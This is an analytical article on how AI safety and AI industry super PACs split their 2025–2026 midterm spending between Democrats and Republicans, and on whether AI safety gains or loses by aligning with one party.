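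Campaign advertising is weak evidence in the other direction. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Christian Britschgi, who wrote the article and supports data centres, thinks this may be because Republican candidates had turned against them too, so Democrats couldn't stand out. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more likely to run these advertisements.

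Voters can oppose data centres without leaving their party. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed having one in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. Local ballot measures also let voters reject data centres without supporting a Democrat. The side that wanted limits won 39 of 41 such measures by Reason's count, or 40 by the survey researchers' count.

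## How AI safety money was divided between the parties in 2025 and 2026

Whether AI safety donors gave mainly to Democrats in 2025 and 2026 depends on whether one counts a single race. The Public First network spent more than twice as much through its Democratic super PAC as through its Republican one, but most of the Democratic money went to Alex Bores, who was running in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Excluding that race, the network spent more than twice as much through its Republican super PAC as through its Democratic one. Most Republican voters still say they want rules for AI, so even if the donors did favor Democrats, they hadn't yet turned Republican voters against the cause.

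### What the two party arms spent

Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) which candidate each advertisement supports or opposes. The amounts below run to 1 December 2026. Those for the Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and those for the Republican arm come from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*.

| Democratic arm | Amount | Republican arm | Amount |
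|---|---|---|---|
| For Alex Bores | $15.03M | For Carlos De La Cruz | $1.49M |
| For Valerie Foushee | $1.62M | For Celeste Maloy | $1.00M |
| Against Gabe Evans, a Republican | $0.60M | For Rhett Marques | $0.96M |
| For Brian Poindexter | $0.57M | For Alexandra Mealer | $0.90M |
| For Colin Allred | $0.40M | For Scott Singer | $0.86M |
| For Bob Brooks | $0.26M | For Kevin Hern | $0.81M |
| | | For John Cowan | $0.76M |
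| | | Against Daniel Franzese, a Republican | $0.74M |
| | | For Pete Ricketts | $0.26M |
| | | Against Briscoe Cain, a Republican | $0.10M |
| **Total** | **$18.49M** | **Total** | **$7.88M** |

The Democratic arm accounts for 70 percent of the $26.4 million. Without Bores's race, its share falls to 31 percent, because four-fifths of its money went to that race.

In July, 75 percent of the network's spending had gone to support Democrats, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. By 22 October the share had fallen to 67 percent, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, because support for Democrats stayed at $15.6 million while all the new money went into contests between Republicans or to Republican candidates. White's tracker and Transformer's both draw on FEC filings, but White's lists $13.2 million for Bores and Transformer's lists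 $15.03 million. With the lower number, the Democratic arm's share in December would be 68 percent instead of 70.

### The Bores race

Jerry Nadler, the Democratic congressman for New York's 12th district in the middle of Manhattan, was retiring. In October 2025, Bores, a state assembly member who once worked for the data company Palantir, entered the primary to replace him. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and the Leading the Future network made him its first target. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that one of the network's early advertisements warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

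The network spent about $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First spent more than that supporting him. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC set up to support Bores, and an OpenAI employee gave it another $200,000. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, started a super PAC that spent nearly $2 million supporting him. Bores's opponents said he was beholden to billionaires.

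Bores lost on 23 June. With 85 percent of the vote counted, he had 35 percent and Micah Lasher, another member of the assembly, had 39.1 percent, according to HR News (2026). Lasher had endorsements from Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Because so many other things affected the race, the four-point margin can't show whether AI money on either side decided it. Many observers thought the AI industry's attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as its enemy.

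A Democrat was almost certain to win the seat in November whoever won the primary, so the $15 million did nothing to help Democrats beat Republicans. Records also list the industry's $8.2 million as spending against a Democrat, though it helped another Democrat.

A Republican senator worried about losing his majority has little reason to resent the safety money spent on Bores's race. But that race was the most expensive and most widely reported fight over AI in the election, and the candidate who stood for AI safety was a Democrat. Someone who saw only the headlines could reasonably conclude that AI safety was a Democratic cause. So it makes sense to count Bores when asking what impression safety donors gave, but not when asking whether they tried to defeat Republicans.

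### The campaign for four Republicans

In July, a few weeks after Bores lost, Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign to support Republicans who had backed rules for AI. It began with more than $7 million in advertising and featured Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

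None of the four appears among the candidates in the network's super PAC filings. Hawley was not up for election in 2026, and Donalds was running for governor, which is not a federal office. As a 501(c)(4), Public First Action can pay for advertisements that praise a politician's position on AI without reporting them as campaign spending. So the largest known sum the network promised to spend on Republicans is missing from the records people use to work out how it divides its money between the parties.

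The group announced the timing of only the $7 million part of the project, so it is safer to treat $7 million and $15 million as the lower and upper limits. On the Democratic side, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's AI safety law and was running for Congress in San Francisco, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. That transfer is also missing from the table of candidates above.

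| What is counted | Democratic side | Republican side | Democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both super PACs | $18.5M | $7.9M | 70% |
| Both super PACs, without Bores | $3.5M | $7.9M | 31% |
| Super PACs and the $3M for Wiener | $21.5M | $7.9M | 73% |
| Super PACs and $7M of the Republican project | $18.5M | $14.9M | 55% |
| Super PACs and all $15M of the project | $18.5M | $22.9M | 45% |
| Super PACs and all $15M, without Bores | $3.5M | $22.9M | 13% |

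Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. The $26.4 million in super PAC spending, the $3 million for Wiener and the $15 million for Republicans come to about $44 million, which leaves nearly $19 million whose party split is unknown. Any single percentage for the network's party split therefore leaves out some of its spending. Depending on how the unknown money was divided, the Democratic share of the $63 million could be anywhere from about a third to just under two-thirds.

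Other groups that want stricter AI rules openly took sides. Tomorrow Together, founded by Democratic strategists, bought $2.5 million of advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). Including all $6.5 million that the group spent would raise the Democratic share of the super PAC total from 70 to 76 percent. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded and technology workers fund, spent over $1 million against the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, but it spent a similar sum against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California.

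### What AI company employees gave directly

Hard money leans more clearly towards Democrats. Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, according to FEC records reported in Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Donors gave more than $12,500 each on average, which implies only about 70 donors, and the top three supplied almost a third of the total.

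Bores received $186,000 and Wiener more than $110,000, together about a third of the money. Transformer doesn't divide the rest by party. By June, gifts to Bores from 45 Anthropic employees had reached $254,000, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Another 34 employees had given Wiener about $200,000. OpenAI employees gave $86,000 to Bores and $93,000 to Wiener, although their company's president was the largest OpenAI-linked donor to the campaign against Bores.

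Direct gifts to candidates are small next to the super PACs' millions, but the candidates control the money. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser told Transformer that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded first, because an outside group can make a mistake that hurts them. Direct gifts also attract less hostile attention than super PACs do.

Bores and Wiener are both Democrats who wrote or sponsored state AI laws, and both ran in heavily Democratic cities. A donor who wanted to reward whoever wrote the two best-known state laws would have had to give to Democrats. But most people who work at AI companies in San Francisco probably vote for Democrats, and these records can't show which reason mattered more.

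AnthroPAC, Anthropic's employee-funded committee, may divide its money more evenly between the parties. It had raised $119,019 by the spring, and Transformer expected it to give to both, but it had not yet chosen any candidates.

### How the industry's split compares

Leading the Future initially gave $20 million each to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission (Koltai 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). In mid-October, a new affiliate, Building the Future, began spending on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. By late November, the network had spent $37.3 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

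| | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Spent by the Democratic arm | $18.5M (70%) | $18.5M (50%) |
| Spent by the Republican arm or arms | $7.9M (30%) | $18.8M (50%) |
| Spent on the Bores race | $15.0M for him | $8.2M against him |
| Democratic arm's share without the Bores race | 31% | 35% |

Outside Manhattan, the two networks had almost the same party split, and both favoured Republicans. Leading the Future's advantage among Republicans grew late in the year because about three-quarters of the support it added after July went to them. More than half of that went to the South Carolina race.

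The donors behind each network differ more in which party they support than the networks do. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to politics over the cycle, mainly to Republicans. Greg and Anna Brockman gave about as much to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, as to Leading the Future. Outside the network, Public First's named donors gave most of their visible money to Bores and Wiener.

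Trump's allies were reportedly annoyed that the AI industry's network supported both parties instead of spending all its money to promote his agenda, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. The Innovation Council, which planned to spend $100 million on Republicans, was partly an attempt to placate them. A president who expects loyalty may treat donors who support both parties as opponents, so safety donors who split their money evenly might get no credit from him.

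Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many of the advertisements didn't mention AI. Both networks praised Trump or attacked him depending on the audience. The industry's Democratic arm told voters in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior". Public First's arms did the same in Texas, with one advertisement for De La Cruz and another for Allred. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes an advertisement for Celeste Maloy that quoted Trump's praise of her.

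The two-sided approach also has critics on the left. A commenter on Transformer's article about the network's secrecy complained that the network had funded Trump-supporting conservatives "with no real commitments to AI Safety" and alienated potential allies on the left by entering contentious primaries.

### Who won

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First supported won, according to NDTV Profit. TechCrunch found that the Democrats in this group did better than the Republicans, several of whom lost. In the best-known races, the Democrats Foushee, Wiener, Brooks and Manny Rutinel won, and Bores lost his primary. Rutinel's opponent was Evans, the only Republican the Democratic arm attacked. Among the Republicans, Maloy won and Singer lost.

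Democrats had their best midterm in decades, so Republicans in close districts would have struggled no matter who paid for their advertisements. A difference between the parties in a group of 17 is very weak evidence of whether supporting AI rules helps a Republican. The difference may still matter. If most of the members of Congress the network supported are Democrats, Republican leaders will see its allies there as Democratic, even though it put more money into Republican races than into Democratic ones outside Manhattan.

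Singer's race in Florida's 25th district is the clearest exception to the idea that safety money favors Democrats. Public First's Republican arm spent $857,000 supporting him and $740,000 against Franzese, a Republican rival. Singer lost in November to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who had received over $300,000 from the AI industry's network during the primaries.

Leading the Future could claim that 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races uncalled when NDTV Profit counted. But many held safe seats and had said little about AI. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to WIRED reporting relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The largest loss was Senator Darline Graham's in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Estimates of the network's spending on her range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, probably because they were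 made at different dates. Flint and Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, also lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. That is hard to reconcile with 41 wins out of 48 unless it refers only to close races.

Both networks mostly avoided contests between the parties. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries. By 26 October it had also spent $7.4 million on the general election, less than a third of that in competitive races. Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election by then, all of it in the previous few days. Republicans therefore have little evidence that either network tried to take Congress from them.

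### Who paid for Public First

Anthropic contributed $20 million and then another $20 million in July, which explains why accounts of its total differ. Axios reported at the end of June that the company had given nothing beyond the first $20 million, and White's tracker still listed that figure in October. Koltai puts the total at $40 million.

White's tracker describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, which is harder to defend. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, when Anthropic's share was at most a quarter. After the July gift, the share could have been up to 40 percent. If the group's fundraising claim is accurate, most of the money came from others.

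Few of those other donors are known. By the autumn, Public First Action had given its three super PACs $24.3 million, counting from the filings Koltai cites, compared with the $5.5 million Transformer had found in the spring. Anthropic's gifts can't pay for elections, so the $24.3 million came from donors the group doesn't name. It was about four-fifths of what the super PACs had raised from outside the network by the end of September.

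Most of the named donors gave to Public First PAC, the network's bipartisan super PAC. They include Amodei ($1 million), the Anthropic researchers Peter Lofgren ($999,900) and Shauna Kravec ($500,000), and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind ($250,000). Anthropic staff gave $3.15 million in all, more than two-thirds of it between 8 and 22 June, the last two weeks before the Bores primary. The PAC then sent $4 million to the Democratic arm and $300,000 to the Republican one.

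A PAC that describes itself as bipartisan sent 93 percent of its transfers to the Democratic arm. The anonymous money was split more evenly, with $15.4 million (66 percent) going to the Democratic arm and $7.9 million (34 percent) to the Republican arm. The network decided how to divide it, so the split doesn't show what the anonymous donors wanted. But the public can identify donors only for the more heavily Democratic part of the money, while the donors who paid for most of the Republican advertisements remain secret.

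### How a donation record becomes a party label

Anyone can search FEC records by donor or employer. Transformer's tracker does this automatically every six hours and groups donors by the company they list, according to *About This Tracker*. The results are useful but not exact. Transformer found $17,500 of gifts from a donor listed as an OpenAI employee, although he had left for Anthropic in 2024, and the records miss people who give a campaign less than $200 in total. A hostile researcher can use the same method to present a few dozen people's private donations as evidence about their company.

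Breitbart, a right-wing news site, went further, claiming that donors linked to Anthropic had given $200 million to politics and that 99.8 percent of it had gone to Democrats. The company's employees gave far less than that. Their direct gifts, their donations to the Public First super PACs and Ziegler's $790,000 for Dream NYC add up to a little over $5 million for 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic was founded in January 2021, and even if its much smaller staff had given as much in each of the two previous election cycles, the total would be about $15 million.

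Nearly all of the $200 million must therefore come from people with looser ties to the company, such as investors, or from years before it existed. Some of it could be both. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic in 2021, but he pledged $20 million to help Hillary Clinton and other Democrats in 2016, when neither party had a position on advanced AI. If the total includes investors like him, much of it reflects opposition to Trump rather than views on AI policy. Money given before 2023 could hardly have been meant to influence AI rules, because there was no national fight over them.

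The 99.8 percent figure leaves $400,000 for Republicans, and Anthropic's staff alone have given close to that. Jan Leike gave $100,000 to the Republican arm and Lofgren gave $5,000, and their colleagues' share of the $300,000 from Public First PAC would add about $220,000. Anyone making a company-wide count would also have to decide how to treat Anthropic's own $40 million, which is more than any of its staff gave and went to a group that supports politicians in both parties.

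The broader point is partly true, though. About 92 percent of the staff's super PAC money went to the Democratic side when traced to the party arm that received it, and their direct gifts probably lean the same way. Breitbart would still have found a strong tilt with a more careful count. The $15 million that Public First spent on Bores explains part of the tilt, since the staff gave mostly to help him. Readers can't see this from the figure "99.8 percent to Democrats", and they can't easily check which donors it includes.

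Donations also came up in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Trump administration fell out over the company's limits on military use of its models. In a message to staff that leaked in March, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump, while OpenAI's Brockman had. He later apologised for the message's tone. Amodei was not a neutral judge, and the disagreement over military use is enough to explain the conflict. His complaint was also about the lack of gifts to Trump, so it isn't evidence that his employees' gifts to Democrats did any damage.

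### Donations and government jobs

Past donations seem to matter when the administration hires people. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a forum essay by a donor focused almost entirely on one issue, draws on conversations with several experts and people with first-hand experience, but its estimates are the author's guesses and its examples are anecdotes.

How much a past donation hurts someone's chances of a federal job depends on the kind of job. About 4,000 political appointees work directly for the president's agenda, and the White House office that selects them has always looked for loyalty. The author heard of one person who lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 gift to Clinton years earlier, and heard many similar stories. The federal government also has about 2.4 million civil servants, who normally stay when the presidency changes hands.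 Screening them by party is illegal, but some people speculate that the Trump administration does it in some cases. The author had heard no similar stories about these jobs and doesn't think anyone checks donations systematically. The author guesses that having given more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20 percent harder to join the civil service. Technical jobs seem to be affected least, and leadership jobs most.

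A donor who gives to both parties doesn't look neutral to the people who hire. By one estimate, someone who has given to Democrats would need to explain convincingly why they changed their views, and give about five times as much to Republicans, to make up for it. Gifts to Republicans who have opposed Trump can also count against a candidate. So if a safety donor gave $3,500 to a Democrat and $3,500 to a Republican to look balanced, only the gift to the Democrat might matter.

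If the author is right, the donations affect AI policy through government appointments, independently of voters. People in policy circles told the author that some important appointments are hard to fill because the best-qualified candidates have all given to Democrats. An administration that rules them out will have fewer officials who understand AI risk, and those it does hire will have fewer contacts among safety researchers. It might then come to see AI safety as a cause for its political opponents.

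The author recommends that people who want to work in a Republican administration give nothing to Democrats, and that many of them give nothing at all. People with no such plans can give freely. This would protect a few careers but could make the public record more lopsided, because the people most comfortable with Republicans would drop out of it. The author also thinks a known connection to effective altruism or AI safety may now be a larger obstacle to a government job than a person's party, and that this was already true under Biden. Having no donations to Democrats on record wouldn't remove that obstacle.

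## What a cause gains and loses by siding with one party

Some campaigners think a cause can gain from siding with one party, though people who worry that AI safety will become a Democratic cause usually assume it would suffer. A party that adopts a cause can do things for it that scattered supporters in both parties can't. Its leaders decide which bills come to a vote and press reluctant members to back them. Its committees hire staff who learn the subject, and some of those people write regulations when the party next wins the presidency. A cause with mild support from everyone may get nothing, because no politician loses an election for neglecting it.

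Politicians in both parties spent years denouncing social media companies, but the debate that followed the 2016 election never led to meaningful regulation by Congress, and judges and juries ended up doing most of the regulating. The technology journalist Casey Newton compares AI to social media in a column that Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises. He meant the comparison as a warning to Democrats, who had just won an election partly on AI.

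Alex McCoy, who organises allies on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer (*The AI safety movement needs normies*) that Congress will pass something on AI whatever safety advocates do. He thinks organised groups will shape it, and that advocates who avoid party politics will find their concerns "left out". The industry has more money and influence than the safety movement, so he wants the movement to ally with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres. A poll cited in the article supports his case. Extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, so measures to prevent it probably aren't popular enough to become law on their own.

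Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks the safety community's best assets are its credibility with experts and most people's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. He also expects a broad coalition to drop extinction risk first when it bargains over a bill. McCoy could answer that extinction risk isn't in most bills now.

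Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI yet. In a discussion of Herd (2026), *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, one commenter cited a poll in which 22 percent of voters agreed with Democrats on AI, 23 percent agreed with Republicans, and 51 percent didn't care or saw no difference. On immigration, crime, the environment and abortion, that last group was only about 20 percent. A party could still win voters over on AI, but the commenter argued that few people vote on it, which gives a party less reason to try.

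A party can own an issue without making it a priority. On the day after the midterms, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, named the cost of living, corruption, and checking President Trump as three priorities. Murray and Miranda, in *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*, don't report him mentioning AI. Democrats also took a long time to pass a major climate law. They held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 1993–94, 2009–10 and 2021–22 and tried each time, but succeeded only on the third attempt. The first shrank to a small gasoline tax. The second passed the House but never came to a vote in the Senate, while the party used its large majorities for health insurance and financial regulation.

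### The climate law of 2022

The Inflation Reduction Act put about $370 billion into clean energy and efficient appliances, mostly through tax credits, and was the largest climate investment in American history, according to Black Belt News Network's *How will Trump's 'Big Beautiful Bill' impact US climate policy?*. No Republican voted for it, and Democrats passed it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve tax and spending measures by a simple majority.

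Three years later Republicans used the same procedure to undo much of it. Their tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed the House 218 to 214 (Krawczyk, *Trump signs ‘Big, Beautiful Bill,’ spelling disaster for clean energy*). The details below come from the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025).

| Part of the 2022 law | What happened to it in 2025 |
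|---|---|
| Credits for electric vehicles, up to $7,500 for a new car | Ended for vehicles bought after 30 September 2025 |
| Credit for 30% of the cost of home solar panels | Ended for systems installed after 31 December 2025 |
| Credits for new wind and solar plants | Only for plants begun before 5 July 2026 or running before 2028 |
| Credits for other new zero-emission plants, such as nuclear | Kept in full for plants begun before 2033, with limits on foreign ties |
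| Credit for clean hydrogen | Plants must begin construction five years earlier, before 2028 |
| Credits for making solar, wind and battery parts | Expected cost cut by about half |
| Credit for capturing carbon | Kept, and raised by about 40% for carbon that companies reuse |

The cuts to the electricity and manufacturing credits save about $190 billion over eight years. An earlier estimate found that repealing those credits entirely would save about $376 billion, so Republicans removed roughly half. That comparison is crude, because the estimates are from different years and the estimated saving from cutting one credit is larger than the earlier estimate for the whole credit. Including the vehicle and home credits, which Republicans ended almost completely, would raise the share. *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025), from the climate policy group C2ES, cites a projection that the changes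 will raise US emissions by 470 million tons by 2035, 7 percent more than under the original credits.

The parts of the Inflation Reduction Act most closely tied to President Biden's climate goals did worst. The economist Noah Kaufman notes in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* that Republicans mostly spared technologies that supply little energy today, such as advanced nuclear and enhanced geothermal power. These cost fairly little to support, and both parties like innovation. Wind and solar credits were central to Biden's plan for cutting emissions, but they also cost far more, and Republicans needed money for tax cuts. American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA’s Energy Provisions* estimates that all the energy changes together save a net $499 billion or so over ten years. The party label may therefore explain less of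 the repeal than it seems to.

Even so, Democrats' votes accomplished a lot. Wind and solar plants that began construction before 2025 can still claim the older credits that the 2022 law extended, and the government had already awarded all $10 billion of one credit for industrial projects. Bipartisan talks would almost certainly have produced a much smaller climate law or none.

Some one-party laws last longer. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act without Republican votes in 2010, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017 despite controlling the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Repeal would have taken insurance away from millions of people who were already using it. The climate law also had beneficiaries, and some Republicans defended them. Senator John Curtis of Utah complained about the "inconsistency and unpredictability" that businesses faced, and he and others won a slower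 end to some credits. An AI testing law would have fewer defenders. The people it protects would not notice its repeal, at least until something went wrong, and many of the companies it regulates would welcome the repeal.

### How often one party passes a law alone

The climate law was unusual in passing without real support from the minority party. In *Congress as Problem Solver* (2026), the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee listed 312 priorities that majority parties in Congress set out between 1985 and 2024, taken from their leaders' opening speeches and the bill numbers reserved for those leaders. The majority got a law on 152 of them, about half. Of those laws, 14 percent passed without real support from the minority party, which is about 21 laws, or 7 percent of all the priorities. A stricter earlier count by the same researchers found 10 clear successes without the minority's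 support among 254 priorities, according to the University of Maryland.

The pattern also holds for the most important laws. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* covers those passed in the decade or so after 2012. Of these, 64 percent had the votes of most minority-party members, and 90 percent had the votes of at least a tenth.

Since 2009, Curry and Lee count seven party-line victories.

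| Years | Party in control | What it passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Democrats | Affordable Care Act |
| 2009–10 | Democrats | Dodd-Frank Act, on financial regulation |
| 2017–18 | Republicans | Repeal of Obama-era regulations |
| 2017–18 | Republicans | Tax cuts |
| 2021–22 | Democrats | COVID-19 relief |
| 2021–22 | Democrats | Inflation Reduction Act |
| 2025–26 | Republicans | One Big Beautiful Bill Act |

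The winning party held the presidency and both chambers when each of these laws passed, and every law except Dodd-Frank depended on procedures that avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule. Those procedures work much better for taxes and spending than for safety rules. Reconciliation excludes measures whose effect on the budget is incidental, so a subsidy for buying electric cars qualifies, but a requirement that AI companies test their models probably wouldn't. The two laws on the list that created large new duties for companies were the Affordable Care Act and Dodd-Frank, and Democrats had 59 or 60 Senate seats when they passed them, more than they will have in January.

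Curry and Lee's figures are weak as advice because they mostly describe laws that passed. Many of the other 160 priorities may have failed because the parties disagreed about them, and knowing that most laws are bipartisan does little to help campaigners on a divisive issue. Also, some laws, such as bills that fund the government, are bipartisan because Congress has to pass them.

But the figures also suggest that a party can own an issue and still pass bipartisan laws on it. In 54 percent of the successes, the majority began with a strongly partisan proposal and then dropped the contentious parts to win votes from the other side. A party that cared about AI could write an ambitious bill, make time for it and then bargain. This works only if some minority members can vote for the bill without their own voters punishing them, which gets harder as an issue becomes part of party identity.

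Environmental laws seem to have become harder to pass once the parties split over them. Heninger counted major federal environmental laws and amendments since 1945 and found many in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, but far fewer after the parties split in the 1990s. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but refused to ratify four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Heninger's count probably exaggerates the drop. He started from lists of laws that the Environmental Protection Agency administers, so he would have missed a tax law like the one passed in 2022. Congress also had less left to write once it had passed the first national laws on clean air and water.

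Presidents can act when Congress won't, but their actions are easier to undo than laws. Clinton signed the Kyoto climate treaty and George W. Bush abandoned it. Obama joined the Paris agreement, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months. Courts have also struck down or restricted many large presidential orders.

### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

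If Democrats adopted AI safety as their own cause now, they could bring it attention and scrutiny, but they couldn't enact a federal law without Republican help because Trump keeps his veto until January 2029.

Congressional scrutiny could still be useful, because Democrats will decide which hearings to hold and can subpoena documents and witnesses. Senior House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the committee that handles most AI bills, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Congress is also much less likely to override state AI laws.

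Democrats could try to attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill. The law firm Akin notes in *A Political Shakeup* (2026) that their control over government funding and his nominees gives them more to trade. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer predicts that a bill on the most advanced models will pass early in 2027, and that Trump might even sign it. According to National Law Review, children's online safety and limits on chip exports have better odds, and many other proposals may not become law before the 2028 election.

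Curry and Lee also found that divided government reduces a majority party's success less than people expect, according to the Niskanen Center's *Unified or divided government*. That is encouraging for a bargain with Trump, but they count getting part of what a party wanted as a success, so a weak AI law signed by Trump could qualify.

A bargain also requires concessions. Leicht notes in *The Flood* that safety advocates might hesitate over the draft Great American AI Act because it would preempt many state laws and they may hope for a better deal later. That hope looks more realistic after the midterms, but a majority that holds out for a better deal can end up with nothing.

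If Democrats win the presidency in 2028 and keep Congress, they could pass an AI law without Republican votes by ending the filibuster. After the election, Schumer sidestepped a question about doing so. Ending the filibuster would make a strong AI law easier to pass but also easier to repeal, since Republicans would need only a simple majority the next time they held power.

### States with one-party governments

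One party controls the legislature and the governor's office in many states, so an alliance with that party can produce a law there quickly. Ballotpedia's *The State Legislative Decade* found that 55.2 percent of new laws in states under full Republican control had only Republican sponsors, and 50.8 percent of those in states under full Democratic control had only Democratic ones. Where the parties shared power, laws with sponsors from both were the largest group, at 36 percent. A cause that needs Democrats therefore has a good chance in a Democratic state and probably a poor one in a Republican state.

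Siding with one party is a better trade for AI safety than for most causes. Most leading American AI companies are in California, so a law passed there can reach them without help from Texas or Florida, and Republicans are unlikely to win control of California soon. Democrats also won several more governorships in November, which Bracy takes as a sign that states are turning towards oversight in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. But Democratic governors weakened AI laws in New York and Colorado, so a friendly party doesn't always deliver strong rules. Giving up on Republican states would also lose Republican legislators like Utah's Doug Fiefia, who has made the case for state AI laws to his own party.

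### If the dangerous systems come soon

For some donors, whether to side with a party depends on when they expect AI to become powerful enough to transform society or cause a catastrophe. If that happens within a few years, a law that lasts only four years might cover the period that matters. The anonymous forum post *2028 should not be AI safety's first foray into politics* (2025) assumes that transformative AI will arrive before 2033, and calls the 2024 or 2028 presidential election probably the most important in human history. In *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election*, another writer cited AI companies' forecasts of arrival before 2030 as one reason to give money against Trump.

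For example, Democrats could pass a testing law alone in 2029 and see Republicans repeal it in 2033. If safety advocates instead spent longer winning over both parties, they might get a similar law in 2031 that stays in force.

| When dangerous systems arrive | One-party law in force? | Two-party law in force? |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | No | No |
| 2029–2030 | Yes | No |
| 2031–2032 | Yes | Yes |
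| 2033 or later | No | Yes |

The two laws do equally well in 2031–32, so the choice depends on whether 2029–30 is more likely than 2033 or later. Someone who thinks the two periods are equally likely should choose whichever law has the better chance of passing. A one-party law needs Democrats to win the presidency, keep both chambers and probably end the filibuster, while a two-party law needs Republican votes, which it may never get.

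The first row is awkward for people with the shortest timelines, because Trump would veto any one-party federal law before 2029. Anyone who expects dangerous systems by then needs Trump's signature, an executive order from him or a state law, and the first two require persuading Republicans. For these people, urgency is a reason to avoid a partisan fight.

Herd draws a different lesson from similar timelines. He cites forecasts that put much of the probability in the 2029–2033 presidential term, and thinks a president could slow AI development without waiting for Congress. He advises electing a president who shares these concerns "from either party", starting with both parties' primaries. A president can set policy quickly with emergency powers, but the next president can drop it just as quickly.

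It also matters that rules outlast one administration because companies will keep training new models after the first dangerous one, so testing has to continue. Herd also thinks the United States and China could negotiate a slowdown, but Chinese officials who remember Kyoto and Paris would have reason to doubt a promise that only one American party supported.

The two strategies also affect each other. Curry and Lee say at least half of the seven party-line victories led to sustained fights over repeal. If an AI law led to a similar fight, opposing it could become a standard Republican promise, and the votes for a lasting law would be harder to find. But companies that had spent four years testing their models might find the rules cheaper than they had feared, and lobby less hard against them next time.

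## Ways to spend across party lines, and how to weigh them

Donors who want allies in both parties can spend in several ways, and organisations in AI, crypto and other fields have already tried most of them. Spending across party lines means passing up some of the best opportunities in the party that is easier to work with. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much one-party giving would raise the chance that the parties divide over AI.

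### A super PAC for each party

The most common method is to run one super PAC for Republicans and another for Democrats under the same parent. Fairshake did this for crypto, and both AI networks have the same structure. AIPAC has instead used "pop-up" super PACs, new groups with unfamiliar names, according to The Intercept (2026).

The Public First network has one arm for each party, led by a former member of Congress from that party. Chris Stewart runs the Republican arm and Brad Carson the Democratic one, Citation Needed reports. Each knows his party's politicians and what its voters like to hear. A Republican candidate may also find it easier to accept help from a group that has never advertised for a Democrat.

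The drawback is that running two arms can look cynical. Koltai put each network's pro-Trump and anti-Trump advertisements side by side, and anyone who sees them together may conclude that the donors believe neither message. The networks could avoid some of this by mentioning AI. If both arms praised their candidates for voting to test powerful models, viewers would at least see a shared aim.

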